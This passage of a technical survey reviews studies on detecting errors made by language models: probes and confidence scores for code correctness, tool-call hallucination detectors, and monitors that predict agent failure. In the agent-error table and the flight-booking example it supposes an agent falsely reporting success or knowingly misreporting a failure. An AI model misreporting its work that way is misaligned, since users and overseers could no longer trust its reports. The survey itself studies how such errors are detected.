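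Detectors built for ordinary text also do badly on code. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) compares several of them on answers by coding agents. LettuceDetect-large, which marks the unsupported parts of an answer, had an F1 of 0.17, while a 2-billion-parameter detector developed alongside the benchmark reached 0.60. MiniCheck-7B, which scores whole answers, flagged every flawed answer, but half of the answers it flagged had no flaw. A detector that flagged everything would get the same result on a test in which half the answers were flawed.

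Transfer from code to ordinary text worked somewhat better than the reverse. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.72 for a probe trained only on code and tested on 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of hallucinations in ordinary text. The probe was overconfident on these answers. After its probabilities were rescaled using HaluBench labels, their squared error was 7% lower than that of a constant prediction of the average error rate. The paper does not compare the probe with one trained on HaluBench or with a text-only classifier, so it is unclear how much signal the code probe missed or whether it relied on surface cues.

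### Programs and verdicts

Program correctness matters when deciding which programs to test, while verdict correctness (whether the model's own Yes or No about a program is right) matters when deciding whether to believe a model's code review.

A detector trained for one target can end up measuring something else. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows this with questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu sampled several answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether each was correct. The model's judgement usually matches the truth, so a probe could be detecting either one. Lu therefore looked at cases where the model was confident but wrong, such as when it accepts 197 as the answer to 14 × 14.

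In Lu's tests, probes fitted on right and wrong answers tended to score a wrong answer that the model accepted above a right answer that it rejected. A probe that measures truth should do the opposite. The pattern appeared in all eight transfers between mathematics and films, across four models, even though the probes read the activations before anyone asked the model to judge the answer. Answers that the model misjudges are the hardest cases for a truth detector, so these results don't show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use. Lu tested no programs, but a probe for program correctness could follow the model's judgement in the same way.

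### Two models, two benchmarks and three languages

Campos and colleagues tested both targets under two kinds of shift, using two models with public weights, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, then read each one and answered Yes or No to whether it was correct. Tests showed which programs and which verdicts were right.

The models were poor at judging whether their own programs were correct. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect programs, ranged from 57% to 74%. Although gpt-oss is a reasoning model, the researchers made it answer without reasoning first. In a check on 498 programs, letting it reason for about 1,100 tokens raised its balanced accuracy from 62% to 68%.

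The benchmark shift is between LiveCodeBench (LCB) puzzles and BigCodeBench (BCB) library tasks, and the language shift is between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same LCB problems. The table compares an ordinary linear probe with confidence, a training-free score. Confidence is the probability of Yes for programs and the probability of the answer the model gave for verdicts. Arrows point from the benchmark used to fit the probe to the one used to test it. All figures are AUROCs.

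| Target | Model | Detector | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Verdict | gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Verdict | gpt-oss | Probe | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
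| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Program | gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Program | gpt-oss | Probe | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the probe's score falls from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changes. It falls from 0.70 to 0.48, no better than guessing, when the probe is trained on LCB and tested on BCB. A probe trained on BCB scores 0.64 there, so BCB contains a signal that the LCB probe doesn't detect.

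Most of the average loss from the language shift comes from the probe fitted on C++, which scored 0.87 on C++ but 0.64 on Python and 0.70 on Java. Probes fitted on Python or Java lost only about 0.04 on average.

One reason verdict probes fail to transfer may be that the models make different mistakes on different benchmarks. On LCB, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed their tests, but the model accepted only 45% of them. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that its Yes was right about 89% of the time and its No about 27%. A rule that trusts every Yes and distrusts every No therefore does well. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is

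AUROC = ½ + ½ · (share of Yes among right verdicts − share of Yes among wrong verdicts)

On LCB, this rule would score ½ + ½ · (0.73 − 0.10) = 0.81, close to the probe's 0.83. On BCB, the model's Yes was no longer more reliable than its No. The same rule would score 0.47 there, and the probe fitted on LCB scored 0.48.

The rule also works in reverse for Qwen3-Coder on BCB, where the model accepted 72% of its programs although only 40% passed. Trusting every No and distrusting every Yes would give an AUROC of about 0.61, compared with the probe's 0.64. Campos and colleagues do not report this baseline; the 0.61 follows from the rates in one of their three data splits. Similar AUROCs do not prove that the probes use the rule, and the rule can't explain the Qwen3-Coder probe's 0.70 on LCB, where Yes and No were about equally reliable. A verdict probe should still have to beat the rule, which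 needs no activations.

### Recognising hard problems

Program correctness transfers better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LCB scores 0.66 on BCB, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on BCB itself. The loss is larger in the other direction, where a probe trained on BCB scores 0.70 on LCB, compared with 0.84 for one trained on LCB. However, confidence, which needs no training, scores 0.65 on BCB and 0.82 on LCB. For either model, none of the trained detectors clearly beat confidence on a benchmark they weren't trained on.

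Much of the signal that transfers comes from recognising hard problems, which raises the AUROC pooled over all programs but not the AUROC among programs written for the same problem.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. A detector gives every easy attempt a risk of 0.2 and every hard attempt a risk of 0.8, without looking at the programs. There are ten wrong programs and ten right ones, which makes 100 pairs:

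| Wrong program from | Right program from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 81 | Wrong program has the higher risk |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 1 | Right program has the higher risk |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within-problem AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same problem, which are all ties, so it is 0.50. The detector is good at identifying which problem needs attention, but it can't help choose among attempts at the same problem.

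The real detectors show a similar gap. When the language changed, their AUROCs for program correctness ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled across problems, but from 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. They would therefore give little help to a developer choosing the best of ten attempts at the same problem.

Results from a question-only probe confirm how much problem difficulty matters. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code scored 0.89 in the same language, as high as the probe that read them after the model had seen the whole program. Within problems, the question-only probe scored 0.51, close to chance as expected, but the other probe scored only 0.55. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found something similar on LCB. A detector that read only the first token of Qwen3-Coder's response scored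 0.86, compared with 0.90 at the end of the code.

The gpt-oss probe, by contrast, separated right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, scoring 0.77 when tested on the language it was trained on. It had therefore learned something about the programs themselves. Its score fell to 0.61 on a new language, so most of what it had learned did not carry over.

Agreement between attempts was no more dependable. Campos and colleagues tested whether EigenScore could predict if at least half of the attempts at a problem would pass. EigenScore needs no training and measures how widely the activations for several attempts spread out. For Qwen3-Coder, it scored 0.50 on LCB and 0.66 on BCB; for gpt-oss, it scored 0.66 on LCB and 0.52 on BCB. A score can therefore work on one benchmark and fail on another even when it has no training that could overfit. Confidence averaged over the same attempts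 was never significantly worse than EigenScore.

### Finding the activations that control the answer

An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with errors in its training data, including features the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that features the model does use should remain informative when the inputs change. They look for these features with causal localisation, which involves changing the activations and observing the effect on the answer.

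Campos and colleagues adapted it to code in five steps:

1. They run the model on two programs, called the base and the source, and record the activations at one layer just before the model answers Yes or No.
2. They choose a small subspace, which is a set of directions in activation space. Here it has six dimensions.
3. They replace the base's activations within that subspace with the source's, leave everything else alone, and let the later layers finish.
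4. They adjust the subspace until the base run gives the source's verdict. The answer should flip when the two verdicts differ and stay the same when they agree.
5. They fit a logistic regression on the six coordinates of each program's activations in the subspace.

If the columns of a matrix R are the directions of the subspace, at right angles and of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + R·Rᵀ·(h_source − h_base)

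Suppose activations have two entries and the subspace is the first entry. If h_base = (3, 5) and h_source = (−2, 1), replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (−2, 5). If this changes the model's answer from Yes to the source's No, the first entry helps control the verdict.

The detector from step 5, a value probe, predicts Yes or No for verdicts and scores each one by how far its predicted probability is from ½. A state that clearly encodes either answer is therefore treated as more likely to be right. A related detector, counterfactual simulation, uses no regression. It copies a program's six coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the same verdict as the original program's run.

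Huang and colleagues tested both detectors with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five natural-language tasks, such as deciding whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts and answering exam questions. They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the language, wording or currency. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed tasks and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the currency format changed in the price task, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while the score for counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

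The advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. On the original exam questions, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. The value probe was also less robust than counterfactual simulation on most of the changed tasks.

The benefits were narrower on code. The table gives AUROCs on a new programming language. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) applied LAT, an earlier method, to code. For each problem, LAT takes the difference in activations between a passing and a failing program, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Campos and colleagues used LAT only for program correctness.

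| Detector | Qwen3-Coder, verdict | gpt-oss, verdict | Qwen3-Coder, program | gpt-oss, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| LAT | – | – | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Value probe | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Causal localisation clearly helped only with Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Across the six pairs of languages, the value probe beat the best non-causal detector for each pair by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). For gpt-oss's verdicts, neither causal detector was significantly better. For program correctness, the causal detectors did not beat each pair's best alternative with either model.

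They also failed to solve the benchmark shift. From LCB to BCB, both scored below 0.50 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. From BCB to LCB, they scored 0.68 and 0.70, well above the ordinary probe's 0.52 but barely above confidence at 0.67. Huang and colleagues' shifts kept the task the same and changed its surface form, which is more like translating a problem from Python to C++ than replacing puzzles with library tasks. This may be why the method helped with the language shift but not the benchmark shift.

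A control shows that the choice of subspace matters, not just its small size. On a new language, value probes fitted on random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned subspace. On the learned subspace, the simple value probe worked as well as counterfactual simulation, which needs 16 extra runs, but finding that subspace takes several GPU hours per layer.

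However, a subspace can control the verdict but be poor at predicting whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, the swap produced the intended answer more than 90% of the time, but value probes fitted there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on a new language. In earlier layers, where the swap succeeded 54% to 64% of the time, the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. Anyone choosing a subspace therefore needs labelled programs to check that it predicts errors.

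### Choosing among attempts on a new benchmark

Ribeiro and colleagues tested transfer by having their detector pick the correct program from four candidates for the same task. Recognising hard problems cannot help because all four candidates share a task, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They fitted correctness directions for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying how they built the direction, worded the prompt and read the activations. The table gives the average success rate over all these combinations. MBPP+ has short Python functions, and a language model generated the synthetic tasks.

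| Tested on | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50% | 43% | 42% |
| BigCodeBench | 52% | 35% | 22% |

The losses are modest on HumanEval, whose short functions resemble those in MBPP+, and severe on BigCodeBench. The averages include some poor designs, but the best design for BigCodeBench lost even more than the average. For Mistral-7B, that design picked the correct program 74% of the time when fitted on BigCodeBench and 36% when fitted on MBPP+. Some directions fitted on synthetic tasks picked the correct program only about 10% of the time on BigCodeBench, which is worse than guessing and means they tended to favor incorrect programs.

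The fitting data might explain the poor transfer. Each pair contained the benchmark's own solution and a model's failed attempt, which could differ in style, variable names or algorithm as well as correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made new pairs by inserting a single bug into the correct solution, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. They expected a direction fitted on these pairs to capture only the fault.

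On BigCodeBench, this direction picked out the correct program 83% of the time when the wrong programs also had planted bugs. On the models' real attempts, it did so only 20% of the time, compared with 57% for directions built the same way but fitted on real attempts. Rewriting the buggy programs in a different style before fitting made almost no difference. Part of the loss came from choosing a layer that suited planted bugs. Choosing the layer using real BigCodeBench attempts raised the success rate to 33%, still far below 57%. Detecting damage to a known good solution is apparently a different task from judging an independent attempt, so a high score on planted bugs is weak evidence that a detector will work on a model's own errors.

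Transfer between similar benchmarks is easier. *CodeTD* (2026) describes a detector based on attention patterns. It transferred between HumanEval and MBPP better than competing methods in 80% of cases. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, so the shift between them is mild.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* reports a more demanding test, in which probes trained on three code datasets scored individual lines from a fourth. On code by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe on that model's activations had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 on three sets of self-contained problems, but 0.57 on RepoCod, which has functions from popular GitHub projects. But on code by GPT-4o, a probe on a smaller model's activations did better on RepoCod (0.66) than on HumanEval+ (0.55).

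Comparing samples worked better than every transferred probe on the GitHub functions in RepoCod, scoring 0.75 for GPT-4o's code and 0.71 for Qwen's. This method generates five more versions of a program and sets each token's confidence to the share of versions that keep it. It needed no labelled errors to rank the lines, but without some, its confidence values were too poorly scaled to use as probabilities.

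## Detecting wrong tool calls and failing agents

A program can usually be tested before anyone relies on it, but a software agent, which works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, often acts before anyone can check its actions.

### Six kinds of agent error

The table lists six errors an agent can make and the signal a detector developed on trivia might offer for each. The pairings are based on how the detectors work, not on experiments.

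| Error | Possible signal | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Low probability on the tool's name | The model may choose the same wrong tool every time, for example because two tools have similar descriptions |
| Wrong argument | Low probability on the value, or samples that disagree about it | The right value comes from the conversation, so a probe for missing knowledge may not respond |
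| Needless call | A question-only probe that predicts the model can answer unaided | The call may be correct in every detail, which leaves an error detector nothing to find |
| Misread result | Unusual activations at the misread detail | Trivia questions come without a source text, so a trivia probe has no training in comparing an answer with one |
| Plan that fails later | A low predicted chance of success at the start | Each step may be reasonable, and the cause may be outside the model, such as a sold-out flight |
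| False report of success | Activations while the model writes the report | If the model represents the failure correctly and misreports it, the report is a lie, and trivia errors are mostly not lies |

Suppose a user in Lisbon writes: "The conference ends on Friday 11 December. Book me a flight home to London on the Sunday." The agent makes this call:

`book_flight(from="LIS", to="LHR", date="2026-12-12")`

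The tool exists, the airport codes are real and the date has the right format, so the call passes every syntax check and the airline sells the ticket. But the ticket is for the wrong day, because 12 December 2026 is a Saturday.

Whether a detector catches this depends on how the mistake arose. If the model divided its probability between the two days, "12" might have a probability of 0.55 and some of five repeated calls would name the 13th, so token probability and agreement between samples would both signal a possible error. If the model miscounted the days in the same way every time, "12" might have a probability of 0.98 and all five calls would agree, so both methods would miss the error. A trivia probe may not help either, because the model could not have learned the date of this user's flight in training.

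If the agent then reports that it booked the Sunday flight when the confirmation shows Saturday, it has also misread the result and falsely reported success. A detector that compares the report with the confirmation could catch this even if no detector flagged the call.

### How often calls go wrong

Calls to tools that don't exist are rare in recent models. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic* (Akash and Gupta) found none in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. Among Qwen3 models, the rate rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell back to 0% at 32 billion.

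Coding agents make more errors of a broader kind. *StateMirror* (2026) examines 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code. It confirms 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among about 121,000 actions, or 8%. Each call either failed when it ran or the software around the agent rejected it, so the count omits calls like the flight booking, which run normally but do the wrong thing.

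### Probes for single calls

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, January 2026) tested a detector that reads a model's last layer. The researchers used Glaive, a public dataset of conversations with tool calls, and kept to tasks such as loan calculations, unit conversions and discounts. They removed the reference call from each conversation and had the model write its own. They then standardised the format and counted a call as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference.

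The detector is a small neural network. Its input concatenates the activations at the start of the function name, the average activations over the arguments, and the activations at the closing bracket. Its accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4%, but accuracy depends on the share of calls that are correct.

| Model | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy if every call is accepted | Wrong calls found | Alarms that were correct |
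|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

On Qwen-7B, accepting every call would have been more accurate than using the detector. The scores may also be too high. Healy and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing, but the results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 calls. Unless the researchers used cross-validation, these results include calls from the training set.

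Healy and colleagues report that their detector finds more wrong calls than checking whether three samples agree. For GPT-OSS and Llama, this result comes from comparing different quantities, because the detector's figures are averages over right and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the agreement check found 79% for GPT-OSS and 73% for Llama, while the detector found 53% and 61%. The detector found more only on Qwen. Even this corrected comparison is rough, because the agreement figures for Llama imply that 24% of its calls were wrong, while 43% were wrong in the detector's test. The detector's clearer advantage is that it needs no extra samples.

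Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. They collected 750 calls from each of 18 models and analysed probes for the 14 models that were right more than about 80% of the time. Most of their linear probes, which read the last token of the call, had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers. AUROCs were about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for models with about 8 billion. The middle and later layers worked best, so the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be the best choice.

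Of Llama-3.3-70B's calls, 10.5% were wrong. About 45% of these errors were plausible but wrong values, like the flight date. Another 48% were syntax errors, arguments of the wrong type, and invented tool or parameter names. An ordinary program can catch most of this second group by checking the call against the tool's specification, so a probe is most useful for wrong values and needless calls.

Yeats and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between error types. They trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors and tested them on needless calls, invented names and type errors, then swapped the two sets. Many of the AUROCs were above 0.75 in both directions, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

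A simpler explanation could account for much of this. The calls use three programming languages, and the models do far worse on two of them. Llama-3.3-70B got 54 of its 150 Java and JavaScript calls wrong, but only 25 of its 600 Python calls. A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call and nothing else would catch 54 of the 79 errors and wrongly flag 96 of the 671 correct calls. Its AUROC would be

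½ + ½ · (54/79 − 96/671) = 0.77

The same calculation gives 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. These figures are calculated from the published accuracy rates. Yeats and colleagues do not report AUROCs within a single language. Recognising the language could also help a probe transfer between error types, if both types are more common in Java and JavaScript.

Language alone cannot fully explain the probe's results. A slide deck by Yeats and colleagues gives an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B on BFCL, well above the 0.77 that language alone would give. For xLAM-2-8b, a model built for tool use, the probe's AUROC is 0.77, much closer to the language-only figure of 0.70.

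A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, probes on the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of correct calls on average. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, these probes would raise 90 true alarms and about 306 false ones. Probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60% of correct calls.

### Reading attention instead of activations

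Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared activation probes with detectors that read only attention weights. They treated the tokens as points in a network, with attention as the strength of the link between each pair. If W holds the link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of each token's total, the Laplacian is

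L = D − W

The second-smallest eigenvalue of L measures how well connected the network is. With two tokens and a link of strength w, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2w, so weakening the link from 0.4 to 0.05 lowers the second from 0.8 to 0.1. Noël and colleagues associate low values with wrong calls. They computed this and four similar quantities at every layer and trained classifiers on the results.

Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the activation probe scored 0.85 to 0.97 on Glaive and the best attention detector scored 0.89 to 0.96. The researchers conclude that the best choice depends on model size. The evidence for this is weak because the 95% intervals of the leading detectors overlap for every model. The activation probe's score for Llama-3.1-8B also rose from 0.85 in the main experiment to 0.92 in a second one with fewer calls, a larger difference than most of the gaps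 between methods.

One of the attention detectors scored only 0.43 on Phi-4 Mini. Noël and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. But the same detector scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the Llama models they tested, which also use grouped-query attention. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes an earlier method of this type that needs no training and reached 0.90 on a Mistral model.

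In tests by Noël and colleagues, detectors trained on single calls also seemed to work without modification on problems from a second benchmark, BFCL, that need two to four calls at once. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attention detector scored 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.94) and the activation probe 0.68 (0.54 to 0.83). The researchers did not test chains in which one wrong call affects the next.

### Why studies disagree about token probabilities

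Noël and colleagues report that token probabilities and agreement between five samples reach AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 across seven models. Li and colleagues got much higher AUROCs from perplexity on xLAM-Agent, the tool-use dataset in OpenHalDet, as the table shows.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
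| Similarity between samples | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The workshop paper gives these scores for only five of its seven models, and the five do not include Llama-3.1-8B, on which perplexity did best in OpenHalDet. Llama-3.2-3B is the only model with these scores in both studies, and its scores are close, at 0.66 in OpenHalDet and 0.62 in the workshop paper.

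The range of 0.51 to 0.62 also leaves out some of the paper's own results:

| Model | Token probability | Agreement between five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In these scores, low probability or disagreement counts as a sign of error, as is usual. Noël and colleagues reversed the two lowest and printed them as 0.82 and 0.66. Gemma's 0.18 means that its samples usually agreed more when the call was wrong, so someone who relied on agreement in the usual way would have trusted the wrong calls.

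How the errors arose probably matters less, since both studies used calls that the models wrote themselves, with no planted errors. But the datasets contain different requests and tools, which may change how often a model is confidently wrong.

The labels differ more. Noël and colleagues compared each call with the reference by a fixed rule, while Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge it. A fixed rule can reject a harmless variation, such as "New York City" where the reference has "New York". Such a call is likely to have the token probabilities of a right one. If a share f of the calls labelled wrong are really right, and a detector has an AUROC of A on the genuine errors, its measured AUROC will be about

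(1 − f) · A + f/2

With A = 0.83 and f = 0.5, this is 0.67. GPT-4o-mini may make the opposite mistake and accept a fluent call with a wrong date, which would leave mostly obvious errors for the detector to find. Neither study measures these effects. Labelling the same Llama-3.1-8B calls both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

The results for agreement are harder to reconcile. Healy and colleagues also used Glaive and labelled calls by comparison with the reference, but they detected 44% to 79% of the wrong calls, with almost no false alarms, by checking whether three samples agreed. The sampling settings could explain the difference, since a model that samples with very little randomness gives nearly identical answers, which makes agreement less useful for detecting errors.

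### Needless calls and misread results

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe that detects needless tool calls by predicting whether the model needs the tool. On a benchmark of agents that search for information, the probe cut search calls by up to 56% while accuracy stayed the same or improved. It also worked in new environments of the same category as its training data. A question-only trivia probe makes a similar estimate, so trivia training may help most with detecting needless searches, though no experiment here tests this directly.

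To catch a misread result, a detector has to compare the agent's answer with the tool's output. The 2026 benchmark that includes answers by coding agents also covers tool output, structured documents and ordinary text. On the coding answers, LettuceDetect-large had a span-level F1 of 0.17, general-purpose language models asked to find the errors reached at most 0.22, and the detector trained for the purpose scored 0.60. That detector reached 0.69 on the whole benchmark.

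The errors in this benchmark were planted in correct answers, so a trained detector can learn how they differ from the surrounding text. The 0.60 may therefore overstate how well the detector finds results that an agent has really misread. Ribeiro and colleagues' planted bugs had the same problem.

### From single calls to whole trajectories

Nobody appears to have published a test of a trivia-trained detector on agent trajectories. The results for single calls don't show how well one would work there, because an agent can recover from a wrong call or fail even when every call is valid.

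*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes estimating uncertainty about one answer to one question, as most existing methods do, from estimating it for an agent's whole trajectory. The trajectory estimate needs to predict whether the task will succeed. It can be calculated, for example, by multiplying the steps' confidence scores or by taking the lowest one.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose one run has 20 steps, each with a confidence of 0.97, and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60.

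| Run | Product | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 4 steps at 0.99, 1 step at 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The longer run is riskier if we multiply the step probabilities, but the shorter run is riskier if we use only the lowest one. The product equals the chance of success only if every step must be right and the steps fail independently. Steps often depend on each other, though. For example, an agent that misreads a file early may act on the same mistake ten times. The similarly titled *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives a bound for trajectories and finds it informative only when the trajectories are short or the correlations between steps are close to zero.

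*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports a preliminary test on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a user and calls tools. Scoring each run by the product of its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on retail tasks, so successful runs tended to look riskier than failed ones. Length is one possible cause, because every extra token lowers the product and successful runs may have been longer. The model's stated confidence scored 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. Random scores, which should average 0.5, got 0.44 and 0.47, which gives an idea of the noise.

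In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested three families of training-free scores on five models and four sets of multi-turn tasks from BFCL and τ²-bench. They found that transfer from single answers to trajectories was "often useful but uneven". Results for token probability depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. Asking the model to assess its own trajectory was the best low-compute method in most settings. Comparing several complete attempts at the task was often better still, but repeated runs can be impractical if the agent's actions have real effects.

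The study shows that some training-free scores can carry over from single answers to agents, but not that a probe fitted on trivia would.

### Predicting failure from the first round

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an agent's run would fail. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained a separate probe for each round on the activations at the end of the agent's latest action.

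In TextCraft, the probes scored 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after one round. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. A classifier that used only visible behaviour and token probabilities was barely better than chance in the first round.

The researchers used the probes to stop runs that seemed likely to fail. Stopping them saved up to 60% of the generated tokens in TextCraft and 55% in WebShop, with thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish. The researchers fitted the probes and thresholds separately for each environment, including a third, ALFWorld, and they state that transfer without refitting is untested.

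These AUROCs pool runs from many tasks, so recognising hard tasks can raise them, as with code. When all T tasks have the same number of runs, at most 1/T of the pairs of failed and successful runs come from the same task. That limit is 1% for the first-round probes in TextCraft, which had 100 tasks with eight runs each, and 0.5% in WebShop, which had 200 tasks. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks.

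### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separated the two kinds of comparison. They used collections in which the same model attempts the same task several times. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, then

pooled AUROC = w · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between different tasks or models)

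In one collection of coding runs, w was 0.00068. If a detector on those runs went from guessing to perfectly separating successes from failures within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

The largest collection has 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models. Classifiers were trained on visible behaviour, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition, and no task appeared in both training and testing.

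| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the same model on the same task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last row uses nothing from the current run, yet it has by far the best pooled score. Within-task scores do rise as the run continues. Short runs dropping out doesn't fully explain the rise, because the score also rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten among runs that lasted at least ten turns.

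Activation probes were no better early in a run. Linear probes read the agent's activations after one to ten turns, on ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. Their AUROC within tasks averaged 0.51 for both models tested, which is about chance. For one model, Laguna-XS.2, the test was sensitive enough to make a true value of 0.55 or more unlikely. Three simple measures of the run's length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 on AUROC pooled across tasks, but they were also at chance within tasks.

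Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that strong early results, such as those of Ruan and colleagues, may reflect task difficulty. This is plausible but unproven. Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models in simpler environments, where failing runs may be easier to recognise, and this could explain their results instead. Across 17 models in another collection, stronger models tended to have lower within-task scores (correlation −0.66). The weakest model scored 0.83, and the two strongest scored 0.44 and 0.49. These individual scores are imprecise because the collection has only roughly 60 same-task pairs per model, or about 1,000 in total.

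Some published monitors also use information that they would not have in practice. Making a prediction 25% of the way through a run, for example, requires knowing how long the run will last. Automata, a monitor that summarises runs as sequences of states, scored 0.63 at the 25% point but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Predictions based on the final length alone scored 0.61.

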